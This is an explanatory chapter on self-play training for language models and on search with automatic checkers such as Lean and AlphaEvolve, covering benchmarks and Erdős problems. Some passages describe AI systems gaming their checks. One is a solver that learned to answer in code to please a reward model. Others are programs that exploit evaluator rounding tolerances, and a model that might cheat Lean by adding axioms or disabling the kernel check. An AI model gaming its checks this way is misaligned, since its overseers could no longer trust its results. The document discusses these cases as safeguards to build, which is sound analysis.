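Developers don't have to supply new problems if the model writes its own. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model this way on short Python tasks. The model alternated between two roles. As the proposer, it wrote a program and an input, and as the solver, it tried to work out a missing part of the task. A Python interpreter ran the programs and supplied the correct answers.

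### One program, three tasks

The Absolute Zero Reasoner starts with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. In each round, the proposer is given a few of its earlier programs and has to write a different one. The computer then runs the new program on its input and rejects it if it causes an error, uses packages that could damage the system, or gives different outputs in two runs.

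Suppose the proposer writes this program, which adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list:

```
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n * n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

The model chooses the input `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and the interpreter returns 20 (2² + 4²). The same program can then provide three kinds of task.

| Task | What the solver sees | What it must find | What Python checks |
|---|---|---|---|
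| Deduction | The program and the input | The output | Whether the answer is 20 |
| Abduction | The program and the output, 20 | An input | Whether the program returns 20 for that input |
| Induction | A short description and some inputs with their outputs | A program | Whether it returns the right outputs for other inputs too |

In the abduction task, `[4, 2]` is as good an answer as the original list. For induction, the proposer writes a description and several more inputs, and the solver sees only half of the inputs, so a program that just stored those examples would fail on the rest.

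The proposer can set a task that it couldn't solve itself. If a program multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, the proposer can pick 53 and 61, and the interpreter returns 3,233. The solver then has to find two numbers with that product, which takes 16 divisions if it tries the prime numbers in order. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still quick, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it on an ordinary computer.

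The solver gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's average success rate on the task, except that it is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver succeeds on four of eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.5. If the solver succeeds on only one, the proposer gets 0.875. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty. Each attempt at one of these hardest tasks provides less information than an attempt at a task the solver gets right half the time.

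### Gains over human-chosen problems

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of math problems, and gave the two subjects equal weight in an overall score. The last column of the table shows the best score in their comparison among models that began from the same starting model but were trained by reinforcement learning on problems people had chosen.

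| Starting model | Before training | Self-set tasks | Human-chosen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

The paper's main claim is that the Coder model, which scored 50.4, beat the best model trained on human-chosen problems by 1.8 points. That model started from the ordinary Qwen model, however, and training the same Qwen model on self-set tasks gave a score 1.8 points lower than training it on human-chosen ones. Self-set tasks therefore did about as well as human-chosen ones overall, which is still impressive because nobody had to collect them. In mathematics alone, the best model trained on human-chosen problems scored 45.8 and the Coder model scored 39.1.

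Learning to set tasks accounted for only 1.4 points of the ordinary Qwen model's 7-point gain. When the researchers trained the solver but left the proposer to follow its instructions without training, the model still reached 45.4. Using only deduction tasks lowered the score to 43.3. Larger models gained more: Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

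### What "zero data" leaves out

The training used no human-made problems, but it began with a model that had already learned from a large amount of human text and code. The Coder model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although none of its training tasks came from mathematics tests. Practice with programs probably made it better at using mathematics it had already learned. Some of the gain may not have required accurate rewards, since even random rewards improved a related Qwen model.

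The Python interpreter is the other large omission. People designed the language and wrote the interpreter, and its outputs correct the model when it wrongly predicts what a program does. These outputs are derived information, because they follow from the program, the input and the rules of Python, but a model that can't reliably work out a long program's result without running it still learns something from them. The researchers also chose the three kinds of task and wrote the instructions for both roles.

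A model can use the interpreter to check any number of facts about programs, but not a fact such as who designed a bridge. To set checkable questions about the world, it needs another source of answers.

### Questions from hidden documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 20,000 web documents as that source. Its model also plays two roles. The Challenger reads a passage and writes a question and answer based on it. The Reasoner has to answer the question without seeing the passage.

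One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger asked for the Moon's diameter, which it could copy from the text. Later, it invented a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The moon was 3,475 km wide and 374,000 km away, and the star was as wide as the Sun. To find the distance to the star, the Reasoner had to know that the Sun is 1,391,000 km wide and then calculate

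374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475 ≈ 149.7 million km.

The closest of the four options was 149.6 million km, the distance to the Sun in the passage.

The Challenger earns the most when half of the Reasoner's answers are right. If one answer in eight is right, the Challenger earns about 0.37, while the Absolute Zero formula would give it 0.875. SPICE's average score was 44.9 with its own formula and 40.7 with the Absolute Zero formula.

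They also compared whole methods, including Absolute Zero and *R-Zero* by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025). In R-Zero, one model writes questions and another answers them, with no documents and no interpreter. The table gives average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
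| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best each time, but its own developers ran the rival methods. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B, the base model scored 35.8, SPICE without the documents scored 40.7, and SPICE with them scored 43.9, so about 60 per cent of the gain did not need the documents.

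The kind of document also mattered. Training only on mathematical pages gave the best mathematics scores, and training only on general pages gave the best general reasoning scores. This suggests the documents contributed something specific, either new facts or practice in recalling old ones. It is hard to tell which, because the base models may have seen many of the same web pages in pretraining.

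Documents are also a weaker check than an interpreter, because the Challenger extracts the answer itself and nothing confirms that it read the passage correctly or did the arithmetic right. Liu, Jin and colleagues report steady improvement over all 640 training steps of their experiment.

### When the most common answer earns the reward

R-Zero has no source of answers outside its models. Two copies of the same base model become the Challenger and the Solver. The Solver answers each of the Challenger's questions several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the Solver's answers match the most common one.

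Huang and colleagues reported that this raised Qwen3-4B's scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. The R-Zero project page lists smaller general reasoning gains for two other models after three rounds, 3.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.7 for OctoThinker-3B. But according to Liu, Jin and colleagues, R-Zero's performance declines after three or four rounds, and the share of correct answer labels falls from 79 to 63 per cent.

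Some of that fall follows from the design, because the Challenger looks for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and the most common answer is least trustworthy on those questions. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) mentions two other possible causes from the R-Zero paper: the questions become less varied, and training amplifies the model's biases.

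*TTRL* (2025) uses the same kind of reward on existing problems that lack an answer key. The method fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. In 64 attempts, the model answers 15 in 32 of them, 12 in 24, and something else in the other eight. The vote selects 15, so the attempts that answered 15 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives every attempt that answered 15 an advantage of +1 and every other attempt −1. Training therefore makes the right answer less likely. With an answer key, the attempts that answered 12 would get an advantage of +1.29, and all the others −0.77.

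If each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer, the share of attempts that answer 15 rises from 50 per cent to 67, 80 and 89 per cent. The share that answer 12 falls from 37.5 per cent to 25, 15 and 8. Once all 64 attempts answer 15, every advantage is zero, and the problem no longer changes the model. More attempts per round would only make 15 more certain to win. Practice on other problems might weaken the mistake, but the reward on this problem counteracts any such correction.

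*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the limit with the data processing inequality. The vote depends only on the model's attempts, so its result can't contain more information about which answers are right than the attempts do. The result usually contains less, because the vote reduces dozens of attempts to one answer and discards how the other attempts were divided.

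*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote in each round, and how checking answers with an outside tool can stop it from winning. If running a short program showed that 15 was wrong, 12, the answer from 24 attempts, could win instead.

### Sharpening

Training on the majority vote makes a model's favorite answer more frequent whether it is right or wrong. Researchers call this sharpening. If training penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, the ideal result for a single problem is

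p′(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where p(y) is the reference copy's probability of answer y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When only the most common answer earns a reward, the formula raises its share and shrinks all the others by the same factor. With a small β, the model nearly always gives the answer that would have won the vote. It has then learned to do in one attempt what used to take many, much as ChessFormer did when its temperature was close to zero.

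How often the majority vote is right limits the gain from sharpening. For R1-Zero, taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score by about 9 points. Perfect sharpening on those problems would have raised it by no more than that, unless practice on one problem also changed the answers to others.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) examined where such gains come from. They trained three models with majority-vote rewards and compared accuracy on each problem before and after. Training made the models more reliable on 44.5 per cent of the problems, which they could already solve, and taught them to solve another 0.7 per cent. It made them worse on 21.6 per cent, where they had previously been able to find the answer.

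The average score can rise despite this damage. A Llama model with 3 billion weights got worse on 53.8 per cent of the problems in MATH500, even though its average score on that set rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. On the problems where it ended up worse or had always failed, the right answer won about 58 per cent of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Stronger models lost much less. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights got worse on only 0.8 per cent of the problems, because its most common answers were mostly right to begin with.

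Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no answer key. The winning answer changes often from step to step while several answers compete, then stops changing once one has taken over. They reduced the rewards for problems whose winning answer changed often, gave small rewards to well-supported minority answers, and skipped many updates on problems where one answer had taken over after competing with others. This raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's average score from 42.3 to 45.5 per cent. On the Llama model, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent. These measures can keep a right answer in contention for longer, but they can't identify which answer is right.

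### The generation–verification gap

A model can do better than repeat its most common answer if it can recognize which of its answers are good. The generation–verification gap measures this ability. One simple version is

gap = accuracy of the answers the model selects − average accuracy of its answers.

Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of problems when it makes one attempt at each, and 55 per cent when it makes ten attempts and picks the one it judges best. The gap is 15 points, and training on the selected answers could pass some of that improvement on to single attempts. If the model chose no better than at random, the gap would be zero.

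The transformer that calculated eigenvalues had almost no gap. Its candidates often included a good answer, but it couldn't judge which one was good.

The gap differs between tasks. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), Liu, Qi and colleagues expect a large gap in mathematics, where a solution is often easier to check than to find, and a very small one in grammar correction. They suggest that the gap may even be reversed in health care. A model can easily propose a treatment, but judging whether it would work may require a trial. They give these tasks as illustrations and don't measure the gaps.

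### A game scored on quality

Most requests to a language model have no single right answer, so neither an interpreter nor a vote can check the response. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead scored responses with a separate reward model. A Llama model with 3 billion weights wrote instructions as the challenger and followed them as the solver. Training rewarded the solver for high scores and the challenger for low ones.

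In some experiments, this contest led to nonsensical answers. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when that was unhelpful. The researchers therefore added a second score, from 0 to 7, which an unchanged copy of the original Llama model gave to each exchange. A higher score increased the reward for both roles. Kuba and colleagues say that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, but only in the sense that the game no longer broke down.

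The researchers compared the trained models with the original on AlpacaEval, using GPT-4o as the judge. An unchanged copy should win a third of these comparisons and tie another third. The self-play model won 40.6 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent for a model trained on existing instructions with the same reward model. Further training the second model with self-play raised its win rate to 43.1 per cent, but without the added quality score, its win rate fell to 40.0 per cent.

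One published response shows how such scores can miss factual errors. After 1,000 rounds, the challenger asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters using the air from a scuba tank. The solver wrote that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times. The seven criteria for the quality score cover clear writing, completeness and a style the user would like, but not factual accuracy.

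Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model's judgment limits how good the trained model can become. That judgment comes partly from people's preferences, so the method still depends on human information even though it avoids collecting new instructions.

### Does each round have to teach more than the last?

Most of these systems improve at first and then level off or get worse. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that this happens when a system keeps producing data without increasing how much its model can learn from it. Proposing, solving and checking all draw on the same weights, so none of them adds information in Shannon's sense. They can still turn what looked random to the model into structure it can use. Tasks that are too easy leave little structure to learn, and if the tasks are too hard, the answers still look random to the model.

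From this, they derive three conditions for continued progress. The proposer and the checker have to improve along with the solver, or the tasks and feedback will fall behind. The model's capacity also has to grow, through either more weights or more computation per answer. Finally, the system has to seek out new information suited to its current level, because it will eventually learn all it can from even a large fixed set of documents.

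Their evidence comes from small experiments with Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. They measured epiplexity, the amount of structure a bounded learner can extract. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with higher epiplexity, and induction tasks had much more of it than the other two kinds. Over repeated rounds of self-play, epiplexity fluctuated sharply rather than rising steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive. They also mention that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to drift toward trivial programs like the one it started with, which returns its input unchanged.

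The measurements support the view that self-play alone doesn't reliably produce better training data. They don't show that learnable information must increase in every round. A model could keep improving as long as each round contained something new to it, just as a student who learns ten new words every day makes steady progress. Liu, Qi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity is a new measure and that some learnable structure may be useless for the task.

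The labels a model makes for itself can also improve over time. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's labels became more accurate over three rounds while the problems it used became harder. The method also used outside information by training on some problems with known answers, and it selected which of the model's own labels to use.

### Longer runs in 2026

Several systems from 2026 try to keep self-play going by giving the models more reliable material to work with. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one model writes programs that draw pictures, and another answers questions about them. Over three rounds, the average visual mathematics score of a Qwen model with 8 billion weights rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent. After two more rounds, average accuracy reached 56.6 per cent with no sign of leveling off. MM-Zero improved for more rounds than R-Zero did, but five rounds are little evidence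 of what would happen after fifty.

*Spatial-Zero* (2026) uses programs that build three-dimensional scenes. The geometry of a scene determines both whether a question about it makes sense and what the answer is, so the model doesn't have to judge either. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to look things up on questions that take several searches to answer. Its search engine can supply facts that were never in the model's weights. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge that trains alongside the challenger and the solver. Training together could help the judge keep up with the other two, but it could also let all three drift in the same wrong direction.

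Repairing software bugs is a natural next task for this kind of training. One copy of a model could insert a bug into a working program, and another could try to repair it. A test suite would check both changes, since the tests should fail after the first and pass again after the second. The proposer would have many different tasks to set, because a large program can break in a vast number of ways, and some bugs appear only when distant parts of the code interact.

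The tests would also supply information about what a program is supposed to do, which Python's rules do not contain. If a payroll program deducts tax twice, the interpreter runs it without reporting an error. A test written by someone who knows how payroll should work would catch the mistake. A model that wrote its own tests might build the same mistake into them, and nothing would then show that the program was wrong.

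## AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve: search with an automatic checker

Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, combine search with automatic checking. AlphaProof looks for proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step. AlphaEvolve looks for programs that score well on a test its user supplies. A mathematical proof covers every case, while tests cover only some, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

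### How Lean checks a proof

To prove a theorem in Lean, such as "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true", a user usually enters commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays the goals, which are the statements still to prove.

| Tactic | Effect | Remaining goals |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | The user may assume h, the statement "P and Q" | "Q and P" |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal in two | Q, then P |
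| `exact h.2` | Proves Q with the second half of h | P |
| `exact h.1` | Proves P with the first half of h | None |

If the user had tried `exact h.1` first, Lean would have reported an error, because the first half of h proves P and the goal was Q.

Together, the tactics build a proof term, a single object that contains the whole argument. In Lean, every statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in other programming languages, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Here the proof term is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A part of Lean called the kernel checks that the term has the right type. The check doesn't depend on how the term was produced, so a language model can guess tactics without making an accepted proof less reliable.

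Users can write `sorry` in place of a missing part of a Lean proof, which marks the proof as incomplete. Most proofs use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have written in Lean. Mathlib and the proofs that use it depend on Lean's logic and three standard axioms, which already determine which statements have proofs. A new theorem is therefore derived information, however long it took to find.

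### Eighty million problems for AlphaProof

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). The current goal and assumptions replace the board position, and tactics replace moves. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. A tree search uses both outputs to decide what to try.

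Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can be any string of text, so AlphaProof samples some from the network and samples more at points the search visits often. A tactic can also split a goal into parts that all need proofs. If one part needs three more tactics and another needs eight, AlphaProof counts the distance to a full proof as eight. It favors the part that looks hardest, because proofs of the others would be useless if that one failed.

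DeepSeek had trouble with tree search in ordinary prose, where a half-finished argument is hard to judge. Lean probably makes this easier because it immediately rejects invalid steps and shows exactly what is left to prove.

AlphaProof needs many different statements to practice proving, unlike a Go program, which can start every game from the same empty board. People had written too few statements in Lean to train on, so DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of its Gemini language model translate them into Lean. The translator first learned from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. It then practiced on problems with a known translation, and AlphaProof checked its attempts by trying to prove them equivalent to the known version. The translator produced multiple translations of each of the collected problems, for a total of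 about 80 million formal statements.

On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60 per cent of the time. But a wrong translation can still be a useful exercise. Suppose a problem contains the claim that n − 1 is less than n, and the translator makes n a natural number. Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so the formal statement is false when n is 0. AlphaProof was randomly assigned to prove or disprove each statement, so it could learn from disproving this one.

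Before reinforcement learning, the network had trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 steps from the human proofs in Mathlib. During reinforcement learning, 90 per cent of its training examples came from proofs and disproofs it had found, and the rest came from Mathlib. Failed searches added no examples. The program gave priority to new problems and to those it solved only some of the time, where an attempt provides the most information.

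The reinforcement learning took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems to make enough exercises for it took more, about 100,000 chip-days.

### Practice on variants of one problem

For very hard problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem. Gemini writes variants of the target statement, such as a special case, a generalization or a smaller result that might help to prove it. Gemini starts from 791 examples of good variants and builds on the most promising new ones, producing hundreds of thousands of statements related to the problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the target until it proves the target or runs out of time.

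Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Experts had translated all the problems by hand.

| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
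| Practice on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 360,000 times as much computation as the first and solved about twice as many problems. The gains also depended on the subject. With practice on variants, AlphaProof solved over 70 per cent of the IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only 20.3 per cent of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translator's success rate in combinatorics was also low, at 33.3 per cent, so poorer exercises may partly explain the result.

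### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Problem 5 was so hard to state formally that their first attempts failed. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Several of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all functions with a certain property. For each of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers, which always included the right one. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98 per cent for problem 2, but only 7 per cent for problem 6.

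Each of the three proofs took AlphaProof two to three days of practice on variants, while contestants had nine hours for all six problems. One of the proofs was for problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all of AlphaProof's solutions full marks. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result one point below gold.

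An experimental OpenAI language model scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO problems within the contest's time limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, and three former IMO medalists graded them for OpenAI. A system can therefore produce proofs at this level without a formal checker, but people then have to check them.

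### Programs that compete for a score

AlphaEvolve uses search to improve computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user provides a first program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that tests a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round, it chooses one program to improve and a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve runs the new program and stores it with its score.

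*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, in which the language model supplies mutations and the evaluator selects among them. Because the model has learned from human code, its edits often work, whereas random edits would nearly always break a program. AlphaEvolve therefore needs only thousands of edits, compared with millions for its predecessor, FunSearch.

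Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems of finding an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity, such as the densest packing of shapes. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Some improvements were tiny. For example, it lowered the best known bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

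### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the result. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. One of his seven products is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), and adding and subtracting the seven in the right combinations gives all four entries.

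A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again inside each block, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. To improve on this, one has to find r products that satisfy

AB = Σₛ Lₛ(A) × Rₛ(B) × Pₛ

for all 4×4 matrices A and B, with r smaller than 49. Lₛ(A) is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of A, Rₛ(B) is the same for B, and Pₛ is a fixed matrix that determines how much of the product to add to each entry of the result. The multiplications that count are the r products of Lₛ(A) and Rₛ(B).

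A method with 48 products has 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights, which have to satisfy 16³ = 4,096 equations, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result. A computer can check these equations almost instantly, but finding weights that satisfy them is very hard.

AlphaEvolve searched for the weights indirectly, by revising a program that finds them. The first program was a standard one, which started with random weights and gradually adjusted them to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starts and scored it by the smallest number of products it reached and how often it reached that number. Over 15 rounds of changes, the language model added features including random noise to help the program explore and a penalty for weights that were not close to whole or half numbers. The resulting program found a solution with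 48 products, using complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows with the size of the matrix, because the method can be applied again to the blocks within each block. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five levels of 4×4 blocks, so the new method takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 per cent fewer. Other methods need even fewer for extremely large matrices, but they are impractical.

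Novikov and colleagues note that earlier methods could multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications. Those methods don't work on blocks, because they assume that xy equals yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found a method with 47 multiplications that works on blocks, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* reports that there is now also a method with 48 multiplications that uses only whole numbers and fractions, so complex numbers are unnecessary. Finding a method with 47 multiplications for ordinary or complex numbers is still an unsolved problem, though Epoch AI thinks one probably exists.

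### A discovery outside the model's weights

Progress in the search for the 48-multiplication method accumulated in the database, while the weights of the Gemini models that proposed the code stayed the same. The models could build on earlier programs only because the prompts included them. If DeepMind had deleted the database, the same models would have had to start again from the crude first program.

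The discovery therefore came from the models, the evaluator and the database together. It was derived information, because the definition of matrix multiplication already determined which coefficients would work. Neither the corpus nor the models' weights had to contain it. AlphaProof, by contrast, does change its model's weights when it practices on variants of a problem, but only in a copy trained for that problem.

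A discovery can still enter a later model's weights if people publish it and developers include the publication in that model's training data. The model then learns it from the human record, like any other fact.

### Evaluators that reward the wrong thing

A search for high scores also finds any mistakes in the scoring. Suppose a user wants to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and the evaluator ignores overlaps of up to 0.000001 to allow for rounding. A program can then make every radius 0.0000005 too large and add 0.000013 to the sum without finding a better arrangement. This false gain could appear to beat a record, and it is larger than AlphaEvolve's improvement to the Erdős bound.

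In the matrix problem, the evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number before checking the solution, so an approximate solution could not pass. Other requirements, such as a program's simplicity, are harder to turn into code. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to score these, but its scores are less reliable than an exact check.

The user may also discover what the evaluator should measure only after seeing the search's results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other specialists using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until it led to valid solutions. This substantial human contribution isn't visible in the final program.

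Even benchmark designers make such mistakes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives the example of HorizonMath, a set of open problems that includes finding exact formulas for certain numbers. Its checker compares a formula's value with many known digits, so a program could pass by outputting those digits. HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers. Another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers did not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

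### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean removes the need for a new checker for each problem, but someone still has to translate the problem into a formal statement. Lean can't detect when that statement differs from what a mathematician meant. If the translation assumes that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a useless proof. DeepMind's researchers found contradictory assumptions and false statements in miniF2F, a standard test of formal proof, and corrected them before using it.

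A wrong statement did little harm as an exercise for AlphaProof, but it matters a great deal when someone announces a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom review an earlier project that ran a proof-search program on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were clearly solved. For another, the result depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The program disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under a second, while a third remained open.

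A language model with full control of its computer could also cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom, changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial, or switching off the kernel's check. A program called Comparator guards against this by checking that the statement and its definitions match a trusted copy, that the proof uses only the standard axioms, and that the kernel accepts the entire proof when Comparator runs the kernel again. Users then have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which Comparator runs.

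### Sixty-eight open Erdős problems

AI systems had solved several open problems by the summer of 2026, but it was hard to tell how often they failed. In a lecture cited by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that companies announced successes without disclosing how many problems they had tried, what the attempts cost or how much people had helped.

Epoch AI therefore set up a test under fixed conditions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and important from those still open in August 2026. The conjectures were already available in Lean or newly translated with the help of AI. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and a limit of 72 hours. It had to submit a complete proof or disproof in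 Lean without human help.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
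| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The successful attempts were cheap, and most of the money went on failed ones. Problems 74 and 126 were well within Astra's ability, but most of the others remained unsolved after two to five attempts.

The test may underestimate a model's mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

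By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

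Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. Lean would reject such an invalid step, but a human reader has to notice it among hundreds of manuscripts.

Results without formal proofs remain the company's claims until specialists check them, and OpenAI has warned that some may contain errors. The most prominent claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, can be zero. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the findings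 and that an advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them. Critics also questioned how others could verify the company's September claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Smaller releases have included more formal checking. In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs containing no `sorry`, the keyword that marks an unproved step, though a reader still has to check the axioms and the formal statements.

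Mathematicians consider more than correctness when deciding whether to accept a result. Bloom describes the solutions to the unit distance conjecture and two other well-known Erdős problems as a watershed, because specialists had already written many papers on these problems. Astra's five solutions had passed Comparator when Epoch AI announced them, but mathematicians did not yet know how interesting the ideas were.

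### What people supplied

None of these systems needed measurements of the physical world, but people supplied more than the axioms.

| Case | Problem | Check or score | Earlier human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof at the 2024 IMO | Contest problems, translated by experts | Lean | Mathematical text and code, Mathlib proofs, a million problems |
| AlphaEvolve on 4×4 matrices | Chosen by DeepMind's researchers | Number of products, after an exact check | Gemini's corpus and a standard search program |
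| Astra on the Erdős test | Chosen by Bloom | Lean and Comparator | Astra's corpus, Mathlib and 476,000 mathematics papers |
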